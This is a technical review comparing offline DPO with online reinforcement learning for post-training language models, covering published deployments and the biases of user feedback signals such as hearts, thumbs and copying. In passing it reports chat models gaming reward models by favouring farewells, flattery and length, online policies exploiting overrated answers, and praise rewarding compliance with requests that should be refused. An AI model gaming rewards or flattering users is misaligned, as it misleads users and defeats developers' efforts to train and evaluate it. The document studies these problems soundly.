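One possible explanation is coverage, since an online run generates answers throughout training and may train on a greater variety of them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind, using a large preference model in place of human judges to relabel four public datasets. The offline method trained on those labels directly, while the online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh answers. Both methods used the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online method generally won more comparisons, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets.

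They then saved every pair that the online run had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained the offline method on them. This gave the offline method the same coverage as the online one, but it improved very little, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Without the shuffling, the offline method would have repeated the online run step for step, so the order of the data must matter. The model seems to learn most from a pair when it might have written those answers at that stage of training. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits Meta's finding that slightly stale answers are good enough.

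Tang and colleagues also tried using better answers, building an offline dataset from those of a fully trained online model, but the offline method barely improved on its starting model. Datasets in which at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model worked better. A developer who can only train offline should therefore be wary of pairs written entirely by a much stronger model, even if the answers look good. Using larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline methods only slowly.

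A second possible explanation is that the labels in offline DPO record only which answer won, even if the judges were nearly evenly split. Online methods usually have a separate preference model, which can estimate how likely the win was. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this separate model accounts for much of the gap. They trained one on the same pairs and from the same starting checkpoint as DPO, and it was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best and worst of several answers.

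Their method, DP3O, transfers this knowledge without sampling new answers. It replaces each label with a mixture of that label and the preference model's estimate, so a pair might count as a 73% win instead of a certain one. Graded labels also give each pair's loss a finite minimum. The results with a 2.8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
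| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but by these figures it closes half the gap. That improvement is still informative because DP3O uses only the original answers. Two older methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than plain DPO, at 54.7% and 58.3%, so the benefit seems to come from treating close preferences differently from clear ones.

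Differences in labels can't explain Meta's results, though, because every DPO run used the same scorer and the same all-or-nothing labels, and the offline run still did much worse. Stale answers and crude labels are probably separate problems, and a typical offline dataset has both.

A third possibility is that the policy is unable to represent the best solution. The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum assumes that it can. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens otherwise, supposing for the moment that data are unlimited:

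- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value among those available, whereas DPO looks for the one whose implicit rewards best fit the preferences, and these can be different policies. Fresh samples do not always close this gap.
- If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better, since it never relies on the faulty reward model.
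- If both fall short in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat them both.

They checked the first two cases on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they instead trained only the reward model's last block and output layer, online DPO beat RLHF. These models were small and deliberately limited, and nobody has shown which case describes a large commercial model.

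Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to have an advantage when data is limited, even if both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. Their reason is that judging a finished answer is simpler to learn than choosing each token in light of everything that might follow. In their example, each answer has two tokens and a preference depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n and DPO's in proportion to d / n. If d is 4,096 and 5% of the features matter, k log d is about 1,700, so DPO would need roughly 2.4 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. That advantage requires a fitting method that searches for the few features that matter, which ordinary reward model training doesn't explicitly do. Still, when they trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 real pairs, the reward model ranked answers better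 than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's original win over PPO to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

### Head-to-head results from 2026

Newer experiments have not settled which method is better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, using Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 34.0% to 32.5%. The study did not run reinforcement learning on its larger models, so it is unclear whether GRPO would still lead at 7 billion parameters, where DPO scored 83.9%. The results also depended on the version of GRPO, as two others scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5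 billion, well below DPO.

GRPO's lead also disappeared on other tests. The five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another on a set of harder maths problems and within 0.47 on general reasoning. Some of the gains on school maths probably came from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking program accepted other formats.

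*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a tie between DPO and online GRPO, but its tests were unlikely to detect a difference. On the same school maths benchmark, DPO scored 94.2% and GRPO 93.7%, compared with 94.0% before either kind of training. On a much harder competition with only 30 problems, GRPO solved six (20.0%) and DPO four (13.3%).

DPO does best where the pairs demonstrate something the model rarely does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models answer from a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. DPO brought models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters nearly to the maximum score, while GRPO improved them only a little. These models rarely produced answers that followed the document, so GRPO had little to reward. However, the comparison was unequal, because DPO trained on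 pairs built for this behaviour, while GRPO trained on a reward for answering questions correctly.

In a narrower test, *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used DPO and GRPO to train a model that writes plans for a separate agent. The agent succeeded 21% of the time with plans from the DPO-trained model and 18% of the time with plans from the GRPO-trained model. The paper suggests that DPO suits this task because the planner only has to rank alternative plans. That explanation is plausible, but a three-point difference is weak evidence for it.

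Offline DPO can even beat online DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training models in several languages, the two methods used the same outside reward model. Offline DPO raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO never moved it more than 0.2 from its starting point. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy keeps producing answers that the reward model overrates and then trains on them. The gains are small in either case, but the explanation fits what is known about reward over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward score while real quality falls.

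### How far do these results apply to a product?

The results in maths and code apply best to products whose answers a program can check, such as coding assistants. For these products, offline DPO has a poor record, and generating fresh attempts during training is worth the extra compute if the checker is reliable. The evidence is weaker for general chat. The benchmarks mostly use a language model to judge single replies, while a product has long conversations with people who may or may not come back the next day. A 22-point gain on AlpacaEval shows that training on Athene's scores also improves scores from a different model. It is much weaker evidence that users will be happier. Meta's later comparison of online DPO with GRPO on live users, described in the next section, is more relevant to that question.

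The laboratory scorers are also more reliable than most of the feedback available for training a deployed model. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong preference labels by randomly flipping some of them before training.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

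Iterative DPO goes from best to worst because each round trains on labels from a preference model that was itself trained on bad labels. When 45% of labels are wrong, they are barely better than random, and few developers would knowingly train on them. But an error rate of 30% is plausible for user feedback, and users' mistakes may also lean in one direction instead of cancelling out.

Even a good scorer becomes less accurate as training goes on. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the answers the preference model was trained on. A developer considering online DPO or GRPO for a chat product should therefore check the scorer against human judgements of the current model's answers, and repeat the check during training, because the scorer's accuracy on the original dataset will overstate its accuracy on the current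 answers.

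## What is DPO used for in deployed models?

In many published recipes for deployed chat models, DPO is a short stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some developers skip reinforcement learning and end with DPO. DPO takes little compute, and a developer can run it as soon as they have pairs of responses in which one has a fault and the other corrects it. In the most detailed public account of a deployed chat model, Meta uses DPO for small repairs and reinforcement learning to raise engagement.

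### Cost and engineering

| Method | Models in memory | Writes new answers during training | How to add another goal | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy and reference model (policy alone with stored log-probabilities) | No | Relabel or replace pairs | Answers and labels |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, scorer | Yes | Change the score | Prompts and scorer |
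| GRPO | Policy, reference model, scorer | Yes | Change the score | Prompts and scorer |
| PPO | Policy, reference model, scorer, score-predicting network | Yes | Change the score | Prompts and scorer |

Memory matters most for large models. The chat model that Nie and colleagues built at Meta and the reward model that scores its replies each have 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. GRPO also needs a reference model of the same size, so its weights take up 420 gigabytes in total, compared with 140 for DPO with stored log-probabilities. Both methods need much more memory for the policy's gradients and the optimiser.

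Training time differs even more. Ettinger and colleagues tried a full range of learning rates for DPO on their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model in about 18 hours, using 64 GPUs per run. Each run therefore took at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. They later extended their reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to about $226,000 at the same price. The DPO figure excludes the cost of writing the answers in the pairs, but a developer pays that only once because every run can reuse the same pairs.

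Combining several goals is easier with reinforcement learning than with DPO, because the developer can score each goal and add the scores together. When Meta's model wrote very long replies, for example, the team added a length penalty. A DPO pair has a single winner, so someone has to decide in advance whether a warm answer with a small mistake beats a dry, correct one. If they later change that decision, they have to relabel the pairs.

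GRPO trains on fresh answers, but the reward model that scores them still becomes less accurate as its own training data gets older. One that Nie and colleagues trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on the September batch, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, the level of chance. Retraining on each new batch restored most of the accuracy, so a team that uses GRPO still has to keep buying annotations.

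### Meta's social chat models

After publicly launching its AI characters, Meta released a new version of the model every three to six weeks. Each cycle started with conversations from users and internal testers. Meta filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters didn't dominate. Annotators then compared alternative replies, and Meta trained the reward models on their choices.

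The next step is rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a logged conversation, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Some of these replies come from a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta considers this model too inefficient to deploy, but a smaller model can still learn from its replies.

Training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 70B uses the rejection-sampled replies, along with examples of safe behaviour, tool use and corrected failures. DPO then uses a small set of preference pairs about safety and image generation, plus some of Llama 3.1's original preference data to protect the model's scores on general benchmarks. The last stage, reinforcement learning, focuses on engagement. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, but didn't use them in reinforcement learning because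 they were too easy to game.

Nie and colleagues describe the DPO stage as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". They accept that its data are off-policy but say it works well enough without complicating the rest of training. This is a practical judgement from people who run the system, but they publish no comparison with a version that skipped DPO, so the stage's contribution is unknown.

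Meta's best example of a repair is in Hindi, where the model often answered in English or added unrequested English translations. Meta collected these failures from live traffic and built SFT examples and DPO pairs from them. It also found that the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts higher than Hindi replies, and collected extra pairs to correct that. On a set of hard cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

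The correction to the reward model was probably essential, because reinforcement learning comes after DPO and a reward model that still favoured English could have undone the patch. Since Meta made all three changes, the improvement can't be credited to DPO alone. The problem also wasn't completely solved. Across the last three versions, the share of Hindi prompts that received a reply in the right language rose from 62% to 86%, while for Spanish it rose from 58% to 98%.

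In another case, DPO may have contributed to the model sometimes repeating itself until it reached the length limit. To fix this, Meta left the token that ends a reply out of the DPO and online DPO losses, and penalised long replies during reinforcement learning. Loops in live traffic fell by 57.8%. Nie and colleagues don't explain why they left the token out, but a rejected reply normally ends with it too, so lowering the probability of the whole reply can make the model less likely to stop.

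Meta reduced stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" without using DPO. It wrote a program that removed them from the SFT examples and from the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and the phrases became 60% less common in live traffic.

### Two live tests of training methods

Meta first used online DPO for the reinforcement learning stage and later switched to GRPO because of a live test comparing the two. Both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data, but the GRPO model had 1.52% higher engagement breadth, the measure of how regularly people used the characters. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all the sampled replies.

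They give no margin of error for this result and no figure for engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters when they used them at all. But in seven of the eight live tests of released versions, the 95% margin on breadth was smaller than 1.52 points. If this test was a similar size, the difference is probably real, though it is small and comes from one product, which people use for entertainment. In Meta's laboratory comparison, neither method was clearly better. The live test had no offline DPO arm, so it doesn't show how much Meta would lose by dropping reinforcement learning altogether.

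The age of the prompts made a bigger difference. In a second live test, Meta trained two copies of one checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one using conversations from the latest model's traffic and the other using conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained with recent conversations had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Nie and colleagues again publish no margins, but the depth gain is more than twice the widest margin on depth in any of the eight version tests.

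Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the gap can't come from the stale answers that limit offline DPO. The copies differed in the conversation leading up to each reply, part of which an older model had written. Meta trains only on the final reply and takes everything before it from the logs.

Another Meta experiment suggests why this matters. The team removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns. A new model may learn its predecessor's habits from old logs in the same way. Old logs may also contain topics that users no longer bring up, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

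Meta also changed how it chose prompts. It had picked those with the lowest average reward to find the model's weaknesses, but long conversations got low scores whatever their quality, and role-play and romantic chats were over-represented by a factor of four. The team now favours prompts on which the model's sampled replies get widely different scores, which also gives GRPO more to learn from.

On this evidence, a team that already runs online DPO should refresh its prompts before changing its algorithm. Nie and colleagues write that several other design choices can matter more than the exact loss.

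### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Several developers of open models have published what they use DPO for. The entries for SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 follow Lambert's summary.

| Model | Training pairs | Role of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | A strong model's answers against a weak model's | Better reasoning before reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Similar, with multi-turn chats and controls on length | Better and shorter chat replies before reinforcement learning |
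| SmolLM3 | Reasoning traces | Better reasoning after SFT |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Answers scored by a reward model that writes out its judgement | One offline stage that combines DPO with a loss for single good or bad answers |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | Answers from fairly recent copies of the model | Preference training, with a correction for length, before reinforcement learning |
| Jais 2 | The model's own answers against a stronger model's versions | Better instruction-following in Arabic and English |

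Olmo 3 Think is the most informative case, because Ettinger and colleagues published scores after each stage. For DPO, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, but using DPO to contrast answers of the same kind with much worse ones improved it. This approach, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

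| Test of the 32B model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | 21 more days of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved the model's maths and programming more than the first round of reinforcement learning did, for a small fraction of what the later extension cost. It also made the model worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised that ability above its level before DPO. On everyday requests, DPO added 9.5 points, all of which reinforcement learning gradually erased. A developer who cares mainly about chat might reasonably have stopped after DPO.

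These gains seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that offline training did poorly on pairs written entirely by a much better model. One possible explanation is that Olmo had already learned to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and from QwQ-32B, a Qwen model related to Qwen3, so Qwen3's text was more like Olmo's own output than a stronger model's answers would usually be.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic-English model available as a chat app on the web and on phones. Its developers collected more than 200,000 preference pairs. For each pair, the model answered a prompt, and a leading commercial or open model criticised the answer and supplied a preferred one. At least one answer in each pair is therefore close to on-policy, and this method takes less compute than sampling throughout training. The developers chose a beta of 0.1 after searching over settings. They credit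 DPO with better instruction-following in both languages, whereas instruction-following got worse in Olmo 3 Think. The paper's introduction also mentions GRPO, but its description of preference training covers only DPO.

A small team can reasonably stop training after DPO. According to Ettinger and colleagues, SmolLM used no reinforcement learning. In the recipes that explain where the preference labels came from, other models supplied most or all of them. A chat app can therefore use DPO without using feedback from its own users.

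Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Lambert thinks it helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. Lambert also thinks laboratories with enough engineers can usually get higher peak performance by other means. Lambert presents these views as hypotheses, but they fit the controlled comparisons and Meta's switch to GRPO.

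Lambert observes that DPO seldom comes up in connection with the best models. This claim is the hardest to check, because the largest laboratories rarely publish the preference losses they use, the number and source of their pairs, or the order of their training stages. Their silence is weak evidence that they have abandoned DPO, since they might still use it for small patches, as Meta does, and see no reason to mention it.

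### A support desk and a social feed

Two narrower products did build DPO pairs from their users' reactions, with opposite results. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that helps operators handle customer requests. A seven-billion-parameter model proposes the next step, such as clicking a button, sending a message or closing the chat. The operator accepts the proposal or does something else.

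The team treated each correction as a preference pair, with the operator's action as the chosen answer and the model's as the rejected one. Running DPO on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy at predicting operators' actions from 76.03% to 69.97%. A related method, APO, did slightly worse, at 68.73%.

Borovkov and colleagues suggest several causes. The pairs came only from cases where an operator had stepped in, so they over-represented difficult situations. Many corrections were also matters of taste, and a review of rejected proposals found that about 37% had been acceptable. Some kinds of correction, such as clicking a control instead of sending a message, were so common that the model could lower the loss by favouring the common action everywhere. The logs were also limited because a rejection interrupted the model's plan, so nobody could see whether an odd-looking step would have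 led to a good result.

The same kind of feedback helped in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. This doesn't prove that SFT is the better loss for such data, because the ordinary examples probably protected the model and the DPO run had no equivalent. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, since it counts a valid alternative to the operator's action as an error.

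T-Tech deployed an SFT model instead of the DPO model. A second model, trained on acceptances and rejections, decides whether a proposed action is safe to carry out without an operator. In a live test with about 15,500 customers in each group, this system reduced operators' active time per customer by 39% compared with fully human support. It handled 45% of sessions on its own, with no significant change in outcome quality.

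*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that lets people say what they want to see more or less of in a social feed. The system keeps a written profile of each user's wishes. An eight-billion-parameter model scores how well each candidate post fits that profile, and the system removes posts that score too low. Meta uses DPO to train this scoring model, not a model that writes chat replies.

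Meta first trains the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on labels from a panel of language models. It saves users' explicit reactions, such as dismissing a post or asking for less of something, for the DPO stage. These reactions are rare, so the panel also supplies preference pairs where users gave no reaction. Meta reruns DPO as feedback accumulates, and one pass uses two machines with eight GPUs each.

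DPO raised the scoring model's accuracy from 98.21% to 98.85%, cutting its errors by about a third. Its F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones, rose from 77.0% to 79.5%. But the panel that labelled much of the training data also labelled this test set, so some of the gain may only be closer agreement with the panel. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the final model scored 95.8% on accuracy and 75.1% on F1. Xu, Qi and colleagues don't report results on human-labelled examples for the model before DPO.

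The extra pairs may be one reason DPO helped here but did harm at T-Tech. They cover posts that users had not reacted to, so the training data stay closer to the normal mix of cases. The task may also matter, since scoring posts is simpler than choosing among many actions in a long procedure. Neither team tested these explanations.

In a live test lasting several months, people with the new feed system dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer than people with the existing one. The new system also changed the ranking and added posts that matched users' stated interests, and no group received a version with a scoring model trained only by SFT. The test therefore supports the system as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from DPO.

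## What do users' reactions say about an answer?

A user's reaction depends on the quality of the answer, but also on other things, such as the kind of conversation, the user's mood and whether reacting is worth the trouble. Developers collect explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as a thumbs up, and infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as copying an answer. Both are cheap compared with paid annotation, and some developers act on them quickly. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* (2026) describes how the company turns users' interactions with its coding assistant into rewards and produces a new version of the model every five hours, so a misread reaction can affect the model on the same day.

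### The signals and their ambiguities

| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | Few people vote, and they may reward agreement or compliance |
| Emoji reaction | Warmth or gratitude | It may reflect tone, or simply mark the end of a chat |
| Side-by-side choice | One answer is better than the other | Users may skim, or choose by length or position |
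| Regenerating | The answer failed | The user may just want a second version |
| Copying | The answer was useful | People copy facts and code far more than conversation |
| Editing | The answer was nearly right | Many edits are matters of taste |
| Replying | The user is interested | The reply may be a complaint or a repeated request |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user may have got what they needed |
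| Returning | The product is worth using | Habit also brings people back, and no single answer gets the credit |

Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns. The tone of their next message was a more common sign of their reaction. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, and human raters agreed with 75% of the model's labels in a sample of 150 turns.

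Replies are an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Negative conversations in this study averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Part of the gap is probably because longer conversations have more turns in which to complain, but people also keep typing when the assistant keeps failing. Meta's character team counted a reply within ten minutes as a good sign, which makes more sense for entertainment than for debugging.

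A developer's average sentiment over four weeks was only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Nam and colleagues also warn that sentiment measures perception. A user may be happy with a subtly wrong answer, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand.

Copying has a different problem, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes with a simple model. A user copies an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of chat replies, but copy 40% of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the chat replies they like. Then they like 58% of the uncopied factual answers and 70% of the uncopied chat replies. A developer who treats "not copied" as "disliked" will mislabel most of these answers and conclude that chat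 replies are much worse than factual ones.

Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating both the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that they would act on it. But the logs only show the product of the two, so a low copy rate could equally mean that people dislike an answer or that they like it but have no use for it elsewhere. The proof that the method is unbiased holds only if the method has separated the two correctly. The experiments also used simulated copying on public datasets, so they don't show how well the method works with real users.

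### Random label error and systematic bias

Random label error flips preferences regardless of what the answers contain, for example when users press the wrong button. Systematic bias favours a particular kind of answer, such as a flattering one.

Suppose 60% of users prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one. If 30% of all votes flip at random, the accurate answer still wins with 54% of the vote (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), but the developer needs about six times as many votes to be equally sure of the result. If instead 30% of the users who prefer the accurate answer vote for the flattering one because it is pleasant to read, and everyone else votes for the answer they prefer, the accurate answer gets 42%. Collecting more votes then makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

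Nie and colleagues tested the effect of noisy labels using pairs of replies from Meta's AI characters, each judged by three annotators. They trained one reward model on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, with one annotator's label chosen at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, both models picked the preferred reply about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. The noisier training labels did not visibly reduce accuracy, perhaps because the second model had more training data. Noisy test labels did make the improvement harder to see, as the same training seemed to add only about one percentage point on test pairs with a single random label.

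A lot of random error in the labels still harms the model if the dataset can't grow to compensate. Zhang and colleagues found such harm when they flipped labels at random before training.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings appear to be systematically biased. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for cases in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average where the distortion had reached their value judgements or actions. These ratings come only from users who chose to vote, but so do the ratings that a developer would use for training.

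### How Meta chose the Love reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose a feedback signal for its general assistant, Meta AI. Meta wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. It chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one, but at Meta's scale that is still a large number.

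To test the link with long-term satisfaction, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with retention, defined as being active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for other factors, including how many prompts the user sent on the first day and how often they generated images. The results are reported as odds ratios. The odds of returning are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so a user with a 50% chance of returning has odds of 1.

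| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Odds of retention multiplied by | A 50% chance of retention becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 | 51.2% |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 | 48.2% |

These are correlations. People who already like the assistant may both send hearts and come back, so a model that earns more hearts wouldn't necessarily keep more users. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction that only one message in a thousand receives.

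Hearts don't stand out in the figures either. A thumbs down is linked to lower retention about as strongly as a heart is linked to higher retention, since 1 / 0.93 is about 1.075. Han and colleagues give no margins of error, so even the difference between hearts and thumbs up may be partly due to chance. They also read samples of the messages that received hearts, and admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes".

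### Training a model to predict hearts

Meta then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message would receive a heart. The training set had a million examples, each containing up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team over-sampled replies that received them until they made up 10% of the examples. The model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with its output layer replaced by a classifier.

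On 5,000 later conversations, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.85. This means that if one message with a heart and one without are drawn at random, the model gives the one with the heart a higher score 85% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% or so that reward models trained on annotators' choices often reach, because the tasks are different. The two messages here usually come from different conversations, so the model can do well by recognising the conversations in which people send hearts. The AUROC doesn't measure how well the model identifies the best of several replies to the same prompt, which is what a developer needs to know.

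Han and colleagues tested this problem on a public dataset of preference pairs. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty, because every prompt had the same chance of a good or bad label. The model therefore couldn't improve its predictions by learning which prompts tend to get good labels. With real hearts it can improve them a great deal this way, because hearts cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing.

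The finished model had several biases:

- It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data hardly helped.
- It favoured farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, which chat models trained on its scores later exploited.
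- It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The model's average score tracked changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But a score that predicts hearts well can still be a bad guide to accuracy, because hearts depend so much on tone.

### Four biases in models of user signals

Nie and colleagues ran into similar trouble with Meta's AI characters. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat, send a heart, give a thumbs up or down, or write feedback. They found four biases, though they don't publish measurements of their size:

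- Delayed feedback: users tend not to react when the model asks a clarifying question, and give a thumbs up when it later produces a concrete answer. The question may have made that answer possible, but the signal model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Ending bias: users often give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common. The signal model learns to reward pleasantries and flattery.
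- Inconsistent ratios: the balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The signal model can predict the reaction from the type of chat without judging the reply.
- Confounding context: a user who was already pleased or annoyed in earlier turns is likely to react accordingly. The signal model gives too much weight to that mood and too little to the latest reply.

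Delayed feedback and ending bias directly favour certain kinds of reply, so training on them pushes the chat model towards verbosity and flattery. With inconsistent ratios and confounding context, a signal model may score only the type of chat or the user's mood. It then adds the same amount to every candidate reply, which leaves their ranking unchanged. This is harmless unless a reply can change the type of chat, for example by turning a request for a picture into a flirtation.

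Meta kept two of the signal models, the ones for continuing and for thumbs up, and used their scores to help rank sampled replies for supervised fine-tuning. The chat model has less opportunity to exploit a flawed score when it is used to choose among a few existing replies than when it guides thousands of reinforcement learning updates.

### What users write next

Users can explain in their next message what was wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumb or a heart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models that people could use for free if they shared their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so it has more test questions and odd requests.

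They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, using five kinds of feedback from earlier work:

- praise
- rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error without correcting it
- pointing out an error and saying how to fix it
- asking for missing information

More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. At Google, 8% of turns had a clear tone. The share is much higher here mainly because a polite request for more detail counts as feedback. The LMSYS conversations also came from a set that other researchers had already labelled for feedback, which probably raised the figure.

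Praise turned out to be a risky signal. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A method that makes praised answers more likely would reinforce this compliance.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to the original prompts, either from scratch or after seeing the user's complaint, and fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on these answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. The models trained on prompts from WildChat scored as follows.

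| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on short questions and the worst on complex ones. With LMSYS prompts, using the complaints helped one model on short questions and made no difference to the other, but it hurt both on complex questions.

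Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague requests but hurts when the instructions are already precise. For example, if someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, training on the improved plot teaches the model to add things that the first message didn't mention. The data were also noisy. The team used an automatic classifier to find the complaints, and when they tested it on their own labels, about four in ten of the messages it marked as feedback weren't feedback.

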